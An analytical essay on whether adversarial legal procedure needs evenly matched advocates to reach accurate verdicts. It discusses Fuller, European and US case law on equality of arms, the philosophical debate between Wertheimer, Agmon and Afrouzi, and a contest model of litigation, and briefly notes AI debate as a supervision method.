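# Whether adversarial truth-finding needs evenly matched advocates

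## Adversarial truth-finding and the principle of equality of arms

An adversarial procedure settles a disputed question by letting two opposed advocates argue it before a neutral judge or jury. Trials take this form in England, the United States and the other common law countries, whose legal systems descend from the English one. Some AI researchers have proposed supervising AI systems in a similar way, with two systems arguing for opposite answers and a less capable judge choosing between them.

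Lawyers defend the adversarial method on the grounds that it gives each person a voice and puts an independent advocate between the individual and the state. They also claim that it is accurate, and an unequal contest calls this claim into question. Accuracy here means the share of disputes won by the side that deserves to win on the facts and the law.

The usual defence of that claim assumes that the advocates have roughly equal money, skill, information and time. The barrister Leslie Thomas (2023) makes this assumption explicit in *Does the Adversarial System Serve Us Well?*, writing that the system "is at its fairest when the lawyers on each side are evenly matched". Many real disputes are far from even, as when a bank sues a borrower, or a prosecutor with a police force to call on faces a defendant whose lawyer met him that morning. How far such mismatches damage accuracy depends on what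 partisan argument contributes to a verdict, and on how evenly the two sides must argue for it to make that contribution.

### The parts of an adversarial trial

Agmon's *Undercutting Justice* (2020) describes the adversarial method as a legal competition with three components: a passive and impartial tribunal, formal rules of procedure, and two or more parties who each present their own case as best they can and oppose the others'.

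English law strictly limits what a judge may do to investigate the facts in a civil trial. Lord Denning set out the position in *Jones v National Coal Board* (1957), where the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the trial judge had done so much of the questioning himself. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Denning said that the judge in a civil dispute may not call a witness on his own initiative, even one who might clarify the facts, and must decide the case on the witnesses the parties choose to call. American courts take a similar position. Freedman's *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* cites an appellate ruling for the view that a judge who abandons the passive role deprives civil litigants of due process of law.

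The formal rules on what evidence the court may hear, and in what order, apply equally to novices and experts, which can put the novice at a disadvantage. Under a traditional English rule, for example, an advocate who does not challenge a witness's account in cross-examination may not ask the jury in the closing speech to disbelieve it. Barristers learn this rule in training, but a self-represented litigant (a party who appears in court without a lawyer; American sources say "pro se") may discover it only after the chance to cross-examine has passed.

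The parties do nearly everything else, including deciding what to investigate, which witnesses to call, and which points to press or drop. A gap in one side's case therefore tends to go unfilled. For example, if the defendant never traces a witness to the accident, nobody else in the courtroom has the job of doing so, and the judge may never learn that the witness exists.

In much of continental Europe, which uses what lawyers call the inquisitorial model, a judge has the main responsibility for finding the facts and questioning witnesses, and the parties' lawyers do much less. Accuracy then depends less on how well matched the lawyers are and more on how diligent the officials are. The officials' record is mixed. Freedman, a committed defender of the adversary system, draws on research from the 1970s in France, Italy and Germany to argue that judges seldom investigated for themselves and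 relied heavily on a file that the police had compiled. Thomas notes that in France today an investigating judge oversees only a small minority of criminal investigations, and prosecutors oversee the rest. Lawyers can still matter in inquisitorial proceedings. An English coroner's inquest has no formal parties, yet the people with an interest in the finding fight hard over it, and the skill and funding of their lawyers matter a great deal. Adversarial systems certainly spend more on defence lawyers. Thomas cites an estimate by Richard Lomax, for the charity Toynbee Hall, that legal aid in England and Wales costs about fifteen times the European median.

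### Why partisan argument might lead to the truth

The simplest defence of partisanship is the cancellation argument. Each advocate looks for everything that helps their own client and attacks what the other has produced. Their accounts are slanted in opposite directions, so the slants offset each other, and the judge, having heard the best of both, is well placed to see the truth. Denning borrowed his version from Lord Eldon, an early nineteenth-century Lord Chancellor, who held that "truth is best discovered by powerful statements on both sides of the question".

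Eldon's wording already requires powerful statements on both sides. If a judge would reach a fair estimate of the case alone with the full facts, two advocates who push that estimate equally hard towards their own clients will leave it unchanged. If one pushes twice as hard, the estimate will shift towards that side for reasons unrelated to the merits.

Unequal resources also distort the evidence. When both sides search hard, the judge sees nearly all the useful material, because each side has a reason to find what the other would rather hide. If only one side can afford to search, evidence accumulates only in that side's favor. A judge who knows about the imbalance may try to correct for it, but she would have to guess at evidence she has not seen.

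Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, defended partisan advocacy on another basis, the division of labour between advocates and judge. His platform was a statement on lawyers' responsibilities for a joint conference of the American Bar Association (ABA) and the Association of American Law Schools. *Lon L. Fuller and the 1969 ABA Code of Professional Responsibility* (Ariens, 2023) reports that Fuller did most of the work on the statement, which appeared in the ABA's journal in December 1958. The ABA's 1969 code of conduct cited it more than twenty times, more than any other reference, and within three years forty-three states and the District of Columbia had adopted the code as law.

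In a passage that Freedman reprints, Fuller wrote that a familiar pattern seems to emerge from the evidence early in a hearing, and the judge gives the case a label. This need not involve laziness or prejudice, since nobody could tell relevant testimony from irrelevant without some tentative theory of the case. But the judge tends to keep the first theory and pay less attention to whatever contradicts it. Fuller thought that adversary presentation was the only effective remedy for this tendency to "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". One person cannot make the best case for both the claimant and the defendant and also stay neutral between them, so the trial gives those jobs to different people. While two advocates argue for rival readings of the same facts, the judge can put off choosing until all the evidence and arguments have been heard.

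Fuller's judge needs two advocates who can each sustain a reading of the case until the end. A brilliant advocate facing a competent one might be enough, but if the opponent is a frightened layman, the judge hears one worked-out theory early on and no serious rival to it, which is what Fuller wanted to prevent. His argument therefore requires adequate representation on both sides, meaning good enough to put each party's case properly, whatever the other side has. The cancellation argument requires more, because two adequate advocates can still differ greatly in persuasive force.

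Adequacy is harder to separate from parity than this suggests, because whether a lawyer can put a case properly depends partly on what the other side presents. A competent generalist may be adequate against another generalist but not against a team with five expert witnesses. Some philosophers go further and argue that accurate verdicts require equal resources.

Psychologists have tested parts of Fuller's argument, and Freedman reviews the results. John Thibaut and colleagues (1972) reported that adversary presentation counteracted a decision-maker's initial bias, but Freedman concedes that criticism of the experiment's method has destroyed its usefulness. E. Allan Lind and colleagues (1973) studied the investigators instead of the judge. Investigators in the inquisitorial role tended to stop searching once they felt confident, even when evidence remained to be found. Partisan investigators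 had a weaker tendency to do the same, but when the first evidence went against their client, they searched significantly harder than the inquisitorial investigators did.

This counts in favour of partisanship even if, as Freedman says, such simulations are of limited use. It also suggests that an imbalance in resources could remove the benefit. The extra searching that made the partisan investigators useful comes from the side that starts out behind, and a party with neither time nor money cannot do it.

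### Money, skill, information and volume

Legal resources include everything that helps a party make its case, such as lawyers, experts, investigators, research tools and time. Four kinds of imbalance in these resources deserve separate treatment, although lawyers often talk about the resources as one quantity. A party can have an advantage in one kind and a disadvantage in another, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest.

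Money is the most visible source of inequality between the sides. It pays for counsel, transcripts and experts, and it lets one side keep going when the other has to settle. *The Constitution and Truth Seeking* (Harris, 1992) opens with the lawyer Clarence Darrow, who told the inmates of a Chicago jail in 1902 that "first and last, it's a question of money" and that their guilt or innocence would make little difference.

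Advocates differ in skill even when they have the same facts and the same budget. Thomas observes that a barrister who has cross-examined hundreds of witnesses will generally do better than a pupil in a first trial, and that a fully funded legal aid system would not change this. Similarly, an expert witness who has been cross-examined hundreds of times will usually fare better than a nervous person in court for the first time, whichever of them is telling the truth.

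Information covers what each side knows or can get. For example, a manufacturer has its own test results, and the police have notes that the defence has never seen. Money is of little help if the opponent has the only copy. The poorer party can also have the advantage, such as when they are the only person who knows what happened.

Volume is the amount of material a side can put before the court. A party may submit more claims or documents than the opponent can answer or the judge can read, a tactic known as flooding. For most of legal history, volume followed money fairly closely because parties had to pay people to write the material. Cheap machine-written text has weakened that link, so volume now needs to be considered separately from money.

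### Equality of arms before the European Court of Human Rights

Equality of arms is the legal principle that each party must have a reasonable chance to present its case without substantial disadvantage against its opponent. The European Court of Human Rights treats it as part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but litigants get less equality than the term suggests.

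The leading civil case is *Dombo Beheer v Netherlands* (1993). Dombo, a Dutch company, said that its bank had agreed orally to extend its credit. Only Dombo's managing director and the bank's branch manager had been present at the negotiations. Under Dutch law at the time, a party could not testify in its own case. The Dutch courts treated the director as the company itself and refused to hear him, but they heard the branch manager. The Strasbourg judges found a violation by five votes to four. They said that each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, including its evidence, under conditions that do not place it at a "substantial disadvantage" against its opponent.

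The test compares one party's position with the other's, and in that respect it is closer to parity than to adequacy. But the disadvantage in *Dombo* came from the state's own rule of evidence, and the Dutch courts could have removed it at almost no cost by letting the director testify.

*Steel and Morris v United Kingdom* (2005) raised the harder question of money. McDonald's had sued Helen Steel and David Morris, two campaigners with very little income, over a leaflet attacking the company. English legal aid did not cover libel, so they defended themselves, with some help from volunteer lawyers, against a team of specialist libel counsel. The trial lasted 313 court days and involved about 130 witnesses and some 40,000 pages of documents. Steel and Morris proved some of the leaflet's allegations but not others, and after an appeal they faced damages of £40,000.

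The Strasbourg judges found that the trial had been unfair. They said that whether a fair hearing requires legal aid depends on what is at stake for the party, how complex the law and procedure are, and how well the party can represent themselves. In a case this demanding, neither sporadic help from volunteers nor the considerable latitude the English judges had allowed the defendants could replace an experienced libel lawyer working on the case throughout.

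They also said that a state need not spend public money to secure total equality of arms, so long as each side has a reasonable opportunity to present its case and neither suffers a substantial disadvantage. If one competent libel lawyer had represented Steel and Morris throughout, McDonald's could probably have outspent them many times over without any breach of Article 6. Although the test is comparative, applying it this way means that the gap between the sides matters mainly when it is extreme.

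Criminal cases show a similar restraint. Sidhu (2011), in *The Concept of Equality of Arms in Criminal Proceedings under Article 6*, argues from the Strasbourg decisions that the judges find a breach only when procedural inequality causes actual prejudice or, in some circumstances, makes prejudice inevitable. This test is reasonable if the main concern is accuracy, since a harmless inequality produces no wrong verdicts. But a defendant who could not build a proper record may struggle to show what it would have contained.

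Equality of arms is even harder to achieve in international criminal courts, because the defence faces the combined political and judicial will behind the prosecution. Newton's *Evolving Equality* argues that perfect equality is structurally impossible there, but that the defence still receives "rough procedural parity" and, with a mature defence bar, the functional equivalent of equality.

### The American cases

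The US Supreme Court started closer to real equality and then moved away from it. In *Griffin v Illinois* (1956), the state had refused two poor defendants the free trial transcript they needed to appeal. Justice Hugo Black found this unconstitutional, writing that justice is not equal if the kind of trial a defendant gets depends on his wealth. Lawyers came to call this the equality principle.

As Harris recounts, Justice John Marshall Harlan objected in dissent that the principle had no logical limit and would commit the state to remedying inequalities it had not created. It could require the state to supply every poor defendant with whatever the richest could buy (levelling up), to stop rich defendants from spending more than the state gives to poor ones (levelling down), or to give everyone some undefined middle amount. The majority had no rule for choosing among these. In *Ross v Moffitt*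 (1974) the Court accepted much of Harlan's point, holding that the state had no duty to duplicate the legal arsenal of the rich and needed only to give poor defendants an adequate opportunity to present their claims fairly.

*Ake v Oklahoma* (1985) completed the change. Glen Ake's only defence to a murder charge was insanity. The trial judge refused him a psychiatrist at public expense, and he received two death sentences. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that due process entitles a poor defendant to the "basic tools of an adequate defense", which included a psychiatrist in a case that depended on his sanity. This was a nearly explicit standard of adequacy. Harris complains that it left a double standard, one for defendants who can pay and a basic one for those who cannot. He would have judges ask whether the issue is contested and whether resolving it for the defendant could be the basis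 for a reasonable doubt. Under his test a defendant gets the expert because the jury would reach a better-informed decision, regardless of what the prosecution has spent.

The right to a lawyer developed separately. *Gideon v Wainwright* (1963) gave defendants facing felony charges a right to counsel under the Sixth Amendment, which, as Harris points out, exists independently of any issue of equality. Under *Strickland v Washington* (1984), a convicted defendant who complains about his lawyer must prove that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there is a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the errors. The strength of the prosecution's lawyers is not part of the test.

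On the same day, the Court applied the same reasoning in *United States v Cronic*, where the two sides were very unevenly matched. The government had spent more than four years investigating an alleged fraud and had reviewed thousands of documents. The defendant's appointed lawyer was a young real estate practitioner who had never tried a case before a jury, and he had 25 days to prepare. An appeals court had inferred from these circumstances that the defence must have been inadequate. The Supreme Court disagreed and required proof of specific failures. Its approach permits a very wide range of inequality between advocates. Quoting an earlier judgment, the Court said that nobody expects the participants in a criminal trial to enter the ring with "a near match in skills", but that the trial must not become a sacrifice of unarmed prisoners to gladiators.

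Critics have wanted the Court to narrow that range. Silver (1990), in *Equality of Arms and the Adversarial Process*, argued that its decisions had given the prosecution an advantage and called for a constitutional right to equality of arms in the United States. The Court has not recognised such a right.

Parity did matter in one later case, as a reason against giving a poor man a lawyer. Michael Turner, a father in South Carolina, owed about $5,700 in child support, and a family court jailed him for twelve months for contempt. Neither he nor the child's mother, Rebecca Rogers, had a lawyer. In *Turner v Rogers* (2011) the Supreme Court declined to hold that the state must always provide counsel in such hearings. One reason was that giving only the father a lawyer could make the proceedings less fair overall and raise the risk of wrongly denying a family its support.

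The Court still ruled for Turner, because he had received neither a lawyer nor any substitute protection. It could have been enough to give him clear notice that his ability to pay was the critical issue, a form to bring out his finances, a chance to respond and an express finding on the point. The Court left open disputes in which the state itself is the creditor and has a lawyer, and cases that are unusually complex. The reasoning in *Turner* depends on a guess that two parents without lawyers, before a judge with a good form, will produce a more accurate result than if only one had a lawyer. That may be right for a short hearing about whether one man can pay, but it would be much harder to defend in a libel trial of 313 days.

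Judges on both sides of the Atlantic mostly guarantee an equal procedural chance or a minimum of competence, but not equal resources. This fits Fuller's view of courts. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) defines adjudication by the opportunity it assures each party to present proofs and reasoned arguments, and a litigant is free to offer no argument. That opportunity protects litigants, but it doesn't ensure that each side can use it well, and accuracy depends as much on how they use it as on having it. Legal aid and other remedies are meant to reduce the difference in how well each side can use the opportunity.

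### AI debate and consultancy

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adversarial debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, taking turns to make short statements, and a less capable judge, human or machine, decides between them. Irving and colleagues hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. They intended the two systems to be equally capable and to train by self-play, so that a model in effect argues against itself. To test whether the opponent helps, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer, often the wrong one. The designers of a debate can choose equally capable advocates, but two real parties who each brought their own AI system to a dispute would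 have no assurance that the systems were evenly matched.

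## The argument that accurate verdicts require equal resources

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued for equal resources in his 1988 article "The Equalization of Legal Resources", which dealt only with civil disputes. Afrouzi (2024) rejects his conclusion in *Leveling Down Legal Resources*, but reports that no philosopher had contested it since the article appeared.

### Wertheimer and levelling down

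Wertheimer assumed that a civil dispute normally has a party who deserves to win, whatever the court decides. He allowed that some hard cases may have no single right answer, and that the party with the better case under existing law may have the worse moral claim. When there is a deserving party, the court's main task is to identify it, and a trial can fail at this even if everyone follows the rules. The political philosopher John Rawls called this kind of procedure imperfect procedural justice. In a fair coin toss, by contrast, the rightful winner is whoever wins the toss.

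Better lawyers, experts and investigators raise a party's chance of winning, but the wealth that pays for them has no bearing on whether the party deserves to win. Equalising legal resources would therefore remove an irrelevant influence on verdicts. Wertheimer thought it "reasonable to suppose" that just results would then be more likely than under a free market in lawyers.

He was open to levelling up in principle, but thought it too demanding because the richest litigants would determine how much had to be spent. If an oil company spent $20 million defending a lawsuit, someone would have to find $20 million for the villager who had brought it. He therefore defended levelling down to whatever the poorer party has in each case.

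The usual objection to levelling down is that it makes one person worse off and nobody better off. Agmon replies that the objection fails in a contest, where one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage. The journalist Noam Scheiber drew the same distinction in *The Case for Socialized Law* (The New Republic, 2014). If Bill Gates buys better medical treatment, nobody else's health suffers, but if he had three votes to everyone else's one, the other voters would have less say. Scheiber thought that legal spending was like the votes, and that guaranteeing "adequate" counsel would therefore never be enough.

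### Agmon's two conditions

Agmon directs the argument at defenders of adversarial trials. The cancellation argument works only if both sides present good cases of similar strength, and a market in lawyers may fail to supply either the quality or the balance. The usual defence of the system therefore assumes, without saying so, that each party has "sufficient" representation and that the two parties have roughly equal representation. Agmon asks only for an equal opportunity to have both, since no reform can stop a well-funded lawyer from making a mistake.

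Agmon sorts disputes by the wealth of each party to show that parity and adequacy are separate conditions. When both parties are poor, neither can pay for adequate representation. Suppose two neighbours disagree about a boundary and neither can afford a surveyor. They are perfectly equal, but parity does little for accuracy when the judge has to choose between two poorly supported cases. Agmon compares the result to a coin toss, which treats both sides alike but gives nobody a reason to expect the right answer.

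In some disputes between a rich party and a poor one, the poor party lacks adequate resources. In others, both parties have enough to put their case properly, but the gap between them is still wide enough to bias the outcome. The claim that adequate resources are not enough without parity depends entirely on the second kind of dispute, which Agmon includes by definition without showing how often it occurs. If it were rare, guaranteeing competent counsel would achieve nearly everything that equality could.

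When two rich parties face each other in court, both conditions hold, and the trial works as its defenders describe. Agmon is not very worried that such parties spend more than other people do. He thinks a judge should be able to find the truth from two fairly strong cases, so the extra money makes little difference to the result.

These distinctions expose a weakness in Wertheimer's remedy, which caps the rich party's resources at the poor party's level. If the poor party cannot present a case properly, the cap leaves the judge without even one good presentation. Agmon would therefore combine the cap with a guaranteed minimum for each type of case. He does not want to leave the problem to judges, because a judge who makes one party's arguments for it is doing the advocate's job.

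Agmon expects lawyers to make little difference where there is plenty of evidence and the law is clear. But a rich party with a hopeless case can often use its economic strength to settle, so the cases that reach a judge are more likely than disputes in general to be close ones, in which resources can decide the outcome.

### Afrouzi's numerical reply

Afrouzi accepts that better-resourced parties win more often and, for the sake of argument, that accuracy is what matters. But he denies that their winning more often shows that verdicts are less accurate. Wertheimer and Agmon both assume that when the rich win more cases, they win more cases that they ought to lose. The extra wins could instead be cases they deserved to win and would otherwise have wrongly lost.

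In his example, a court hears 100 civil disputes between a rich party and a poor one, and each side deserves to win 50. When the parties have equal resources, the court decides 80 cases correctly. Each side wins 50 cases, 40 because it deserved to and 10 through the court's error. If the rich parties can spend freely, they win 60 cases and the poor parties win 40.

The ten extra victories must come from the 50 cases that the rich were losing before. They deserved to lose 40 of those and lost the other 10 by mistake. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% if all ten victories come from the 40, since each is a new error, and rises to 90% if they all come from the mistaken losses, since each corrects an error. Afrouzi also works out two mixtures, which give 72% and 88%.

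| The rich parties' ten extra wins | Rich: deserved wins | Rich: wins by error | Poor: deserved wins | Poor: wins by error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal resources) | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| All undeserved | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 70% |
| Nine undeserved, one a correction | 41 | 19 | 31 | 9 | 72% |
| One undeserved, nine corrections | 49 | 11 | 39 | 1 | 88% |
| All corrections | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 90% |

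Each correction adds a percentage point and each new error takes one away, so inequality improves accuracy whenever more than half of the extra wins are corrections. In the most favourable case, poor parties who deserve to win still win 40 times out of 50, as they did with equal resources, and the only wins the poor lose are the ten they did not deserve. In the least favourable case, deserving poor parties win only 30 times out of 50.

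Afrouzi is right that unequal win rates don't by themselves show that courts are inaccurate. He argues that critics of a free market in lawyers must either object to the inequality itself or show that it causes more errors than it prevents. He doesn't claim that such a market is good or even justifiable.

By the same arithmetic, his reply can defend only a modest advantage for the rich, because in this example they have only ten mistaken losses to correct. If they won 70 cases instead of 60, they would have twenty more wins than with equal resources. At least ten of those would be undeserved, so accuracy could be no higher than the 80% that equal resources produce. Above 70 wins, accuracy would fall below 80%, however honestly the rich parties' lawyers behaved.

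Real win rates can settle the matter only if we know how many cases each side deserved to win. A lender that sues over unpaid loans may win nine cases in ten because nine in ten borrowers owe the money. Afrouzi's assumption that each side deserves to win half the cases is fair for an example, but it is a poor guide to any particular court.

Afrouzi also treats 80% as the accuracy of a system that has levelled down, but such a court's accuracy depends on the level at which the sides become equal. It might be much lower than 80% if neither party had a lawyer, and higher if both had good ones. This point strengthens his case against Wertheimer, who would cut the richer side's resources to whatever the poorer side has. It helps him less against Agmon, who adds a minimum, and has little bearing on levelling up, which Afrouzi says he objects to much less.

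### What extra money buys

The argument depends on how additional legal spending affects verdicts, which none of these philosophers has measured. The spending may mostly help rich parties win cases they should lose, or mostly protect them from losing cases they should win.

Afrouzi suspects that lawful spending on legal resources is more likely to stop a court from making a mistake than to trick it into one. Rich people can also fabricate evidence or bribe a judge, but he says those are crimes that nobody would describe as spending on legal resources. He concedes that evidence could prove him wrong, but says that anyone who wants to level down must supply it.

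This inference from fraud to honest help is too quick, because much lawful advocacy can also win a case that should be lost. A lawyer need not call a witness whose evidence would lose her client the case, and under the English rule that Lord Denning described, the judge in a civil trial cannot call that witness either. She can also make a truthful but nervous witness look dishonest, using the same skill in cross-examination that would expose a liar, and her client pays for that skill in both cases.

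Afrouzi's starting figures also make his intuition more demanding than it seems. When resources are equal, deserved losses by the rich outnumber mistaken ones four to one. If extra spending were equally likely to reverse any of these losses, eight of the ten new wins would be undeserved and accuracy would fall to 74%. To keep accuracy from falling, the spending must be four times as likely to reverse a mistaken loss as a deserved one. If courts were 90% accurate at the start, it would have to be nine times as likely, because there would be fewer mistakes to correct. Being right surely makes a case easier to win, and a formal model of the contest can express how much easier, but it is much less certain that the difference is fourfold.

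Wertheimer's position is no better supported. He found it reasonable to suppose that equality would improve accuracy, while Afrouzi finds the opposite more plausible. It isn't clear why only one of them should bear the burden of proof. A reformer who wants to forbid people from spending their own money on their defence probably owes some evidence of harm. But someone who defends the existing market on the grounds that it makes verdicts more accurate is also making a factual claim.

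Individual cases can be hard to classify. Scheiber offers Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, as an example of a man who bought more justice than other people can. Skilling spent more than $65 million on his legal team and had his 24-year prison sentence cut roughly in half. Yet the Supreme Court agreed with his lawyers about a flaw in the statute used to convict him, and a lower court, though it let the conviction stand, noted that the trial judge had made a sentencing mistake. On those facts, the lawyers he paid for uncovered real legal errors, as Afrouzi would predict. An unknown number of defendants who cannot afford such a team may be serving sentences that contain similar mistakes.

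Verdicts are an incomplete measure because many disputes never produce one. Kaplan and Paldor (2023) describe a person who gives in to an unjustified demand from a financial giant, having no real option of fighting it in court. They consider this highly typical of civil litigation and say that most Americans who face a mighty adversary give up their rights instead of asserting them. Afrouzi's 100 disputes contain no such people. Suppose, using an invented figure, that for every 100 cases a court decided, another 20 ended earlier because a deserving poor party gave in. If the court decided 90 of its 100 cases correctly, 90 of the 120 disputes, or 75%, would end correctly. A court could therefore have an excellent record on the cases it heard while the wrong side prevailed in many others.

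### Too little on one side or too much on the other

Afrouzi also makes an argument that does not depend on his numbers. In a contest, a party that presents no case loses by default, even if it deserved to win, and resources prevent that. He thinks that when a poor party with a good claim loses to a rich one, the cause is the poor party's lack of sufficient resources, not the rich party's surplus. The poor may lose good cases just as often to other poor people, but against poor opponents they also win bad cases about as often, so the errors even out and nobody notices a disparity.

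If that is right, helping the poorer party makes more sense than limiting the richer party's resources. A tenant might have a sound defence to eviction but be unable to find the relevant statute. Taking away the landlord's lawyer would not help her find it. It might improve her chances of winning, but only because the landlord would be as likely as she is to get things wrong. A competent lawyer for the tenant would improve her chances by showing the court why she should win.

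Afrouzi says that a stronger case does not raise a party's chance of winning unjustly unless the opponent fails to put up a good enough case. This exception will often apply when a rich party faces a poor one. The rich party's surplus and the poor party's shortage then together make an unjust win more likely, and an observer could blame either. It still makes sense to remedy the shortage first, as long as a court can determine what is "good enough" without looking at the other side.

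Frederick Wilmot-Smith's book *Equal Justice* (2019) examines what justice demands of the design of a legal system. According to Higgins (2021), in *What Price Are We Willing to Pay for the Dream of Equal Justice?*, Wilmot-Smith starts from the conventional idea that everybody should have a basic level of legal resources, which he calls a fairness floor. As he works out what that floor must contain, "enough" comes to mean "roughly equal". In an adversarial system, how effective one party's lawyer is depends on how effective the other's is, so nobody can say what would be enough without knowing the opponent.

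The argument is persuasive for disputes like the McDonald's libel trial, where one side could keep adding witnesses and documents that the other had to answer. It is less persuasive where a case requires only a limited amount of work. In a short hearing about whether a tenant has paid her rent, the evidence may be three receipts and a bank statement, and a second or third lawyer for the landlord would have nothing to do.

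In *Examining the Case for Socialized Law* (2020), a review of Wilmot-Smith's book, Gilles and Friedman question whether the rich are the right opponents to worry about. Capping a rich party's spending helps a poor one only if the two are fighting each other. In many of the cases that matter most to poor people, such as those over child custody, welfare benefits or their own liberty, the opponent is the state. In others it is a landlord's management company, an insurer or a debt collector. The reviewers estimate that these institutions mostly use lawyers of middling ability. They have the advantage because they are in court all the time and the poor person usually has no lawyer. The state also has many lawyers and powers to gather information that nobody else has.

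Gilles and Friedman are describing their experience of legal practice, not reporting a finding. If they are right, most of the harm in routine cases comes from inadequacy, as Afrouzi suspects. Parity would then matter mainly in the smaller class of disputes where both sides have counsel and one can greatly outspend the other.

Wilmot-Smith argues that the rich party's spending helps to cause the poor party's inadequate representation, even when the two never meet in court. Good lawyers are scarce, and when rich clients can outbid everyone else for them, the rest of the population must choose from those who remain. The reviewers answer that lawyers are not interchangeable, because those who serve the wealthy do quite different work from those who serve the poor. If new rules pushed a specialist in corporate mergers out of that market, they say, the specialist would be more likely to join an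 investment bank than to retrain in child custody. This objection is strong for merger specialists but weaker for trial lawyers, whose skills transfer more easily from a corporate fraud case to a burglary case.

### Who bears the errors

Wilmot-Smith argues for equality mainly because it would distribute mistakes fairly, which a court could do without becoming more accurate. As Higgins explains the argument, setting up a legal system is morally risky because the law forbids people to use force to take what is theirs and makes them submit to a procedure that will sometimes get the answer wrong. Nobody can eliminate that risk, and the rich have no better claim to be spared it than the poor, so everyone should bear an equal share.

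Afrouzi's figures show that sharing the risk of error equally can mean more errors. With equal resources, 20 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, and the errors fall equally on rich and poor. In his most favourable unequal case, only ten are wrong, but all ten go against poor parties who deserved to win. Somebody who cares only about the number of errors should prefer the unequal system, while somebody who thinks people should share the risk equally has a reason to prefer equal resources.

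Wilmot-Smith may not be committed to that choice. Higgins reports that he would permit unequal resources if they left the poor no worse off than some alternative arrangement would. In the favourable case the poor lose only victories they had no right to, and it is hard to see how that wrongs them. They could still say that they would have been better off under an arrangement that prevented some of their own mistaken losses instead of all of the rich parties'.

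Higgins also compares disputes with one another. If two people in the same legal position get different results, at least one result must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which. He points out that it is unusual to know a court has made an error, because there is normally no independent test of whether it decided correctly. In an ordinary dispute between unequal sides, an observer can only suspect that the stronger side won because it was stronger.

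Scheiber describes two cases from Fort Worth, Texas, that come close to such a comparison. Eric Miller and Ethan Couch were both 16 when they drove drunk and killed people. Miller killed one person in 2004, and Couch killed four nearly ten years later. Miller's grandfather could not afford a private lawyer, and the court-appointed lawyer advised Miller to plead not guilty. He received 20 years for murder. Couch's parents hired two prominent lawyers, who had him admit responsibility, and a psychologist, who testified that his wealthy upbringing had left him blameless. The same judge gave him probation. The cases also differed in their pleas and charges, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the lawyers, but it is hard to believe that both sentences were right.

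Equal resources would reduce inconsistencies like this one without ending them. As Higgins notes, two equally talented sets of lawyers and judges can consider the same question in good faith and reach different answers. Equal spending would not equalise effort either, since one party may work harder on the case than the other. Equal justice also does not entitle anybody to unlimited resources. A society has to decide how much accuracy it is willing to pay for, and it could fund everyone equally but too little for cases to be decided well.

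### Criminal trials

Criminal procedure deliberately treats the two sides unequally. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Criminal trials reflect this preference by requiring the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant needs only to show that the claim is more likely true than not. In theory, prosecutors also represent the public's interest in a just result, while defence lawyers may work single-mindedly for their clients.

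For this reason Wertheimer did not extend levelling down to criminal defendants, who he thought should be free to buy the best representation available. Agmon disagrees. He argues that the rules already favour defendants by the amount that society has judged right, and that private wealth would add to that advantage until trials might fail to convict guilty people who were rich enough. If defendants needed unlimited funds to stand up to the state, poor defendants would need them too, and no state could provide them.

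Afrouzi repeats his calculation for criminal courts, where rich and poor defendants face the prosecution instead of each other, so the rich can do better without the poor doing worse. Suppose again that courts are right 80% of the time, that half of all defendants are guilty, and that money raises the acquittal rate of rich defendants from 50% to 60%. Accuracy in rich defendants' cases falls to 70% if all the extra acquittals go to guilty people and rises to 90% if they all go to innocent people. With equal numbers of rich and poor defendants, overall accuracy would be 75% in the first case and 85% in the second. His two mixed cases give 76% and 84%.

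An accuracy rate weights every error equally, however, while Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In the worse of the mixed cases, for every 100 rich defendants, nine more guilty people go free and one fewer innocent person goes to prison, so accuracy among those defendants drops from 80% to 72%. Anybody who took Blackstone's ratio literally would accept this exchange, because nine is fewer than ten. Spending that makes criminal courts less accurate can therefore still serve the purpose for which lawyers tilted the procedure in defendants' favor.

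None of this helps the much larger number of defendants who have less money than the prosecution. Their lack of money works against the advantage that the rules give them. A high standard of proof protects an innocent person only if somebody finds and presents the grounds for doubt, and an overworked appointed lawyer may not. Agmon doubts that prosecutors will make up for this by holding back. In practice they fight as hard as other lawyers do, because their superiors judge them by the people they imprison or because they sincerely believe they are pursuing justice.

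Gilles and Friedman would instead give more money to local prosecutors whom rich defendants can overwhelm. Agmon thinks it unreasonable to expect the state, which must divide its budget among thousands of cases, to match what a wealthy person can spend on one. More money for prosecutors could also widen their advantage over other defendants, unless it went only to cases against the rich. The protections of a criminal trial do little for defendants who never have one, and Agmon acknowledges that the overwhelming majority of criminal cases end in a plea bargain. Those defendants have to weigh the prosecutor's offer with whatever legal help they can get.

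## A model of a contest between unequal sides

Economists have modelled mathematically the dispute between Wertheimer and Afrouzi over what extra legal spending buys. In a contest model of litigation, each side chooses how much effort to put into the case, and a formula calculates its chance of winning from both sides' efforts and the merits. The formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 work on rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture wealth that already exists, as when several firms lobby for one licence.

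### The litigation success function

Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, adapted the idea to lawsuits. Their litigation success function makes the plaintiff's chance of winning depend on the defendant's true degree of fault, F, which lies between 0 and 1, and on the efforts of the plaintiff (p) and the defendant (d):

plaintiff's chance = F·pʳ / (F·pʳ + (1 − F)·dʳ)

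Effort can stand for lawyers' hours, pages of documents or anything else that helps to make a case. The exponent r sets how much effort matters. If r is 0, effort has no effect and the plaintiff wins with probability F. If r is 1, a side that doubles its effort doubles the weight of its case. If r is ½, it needs four times the effort to double that weight.

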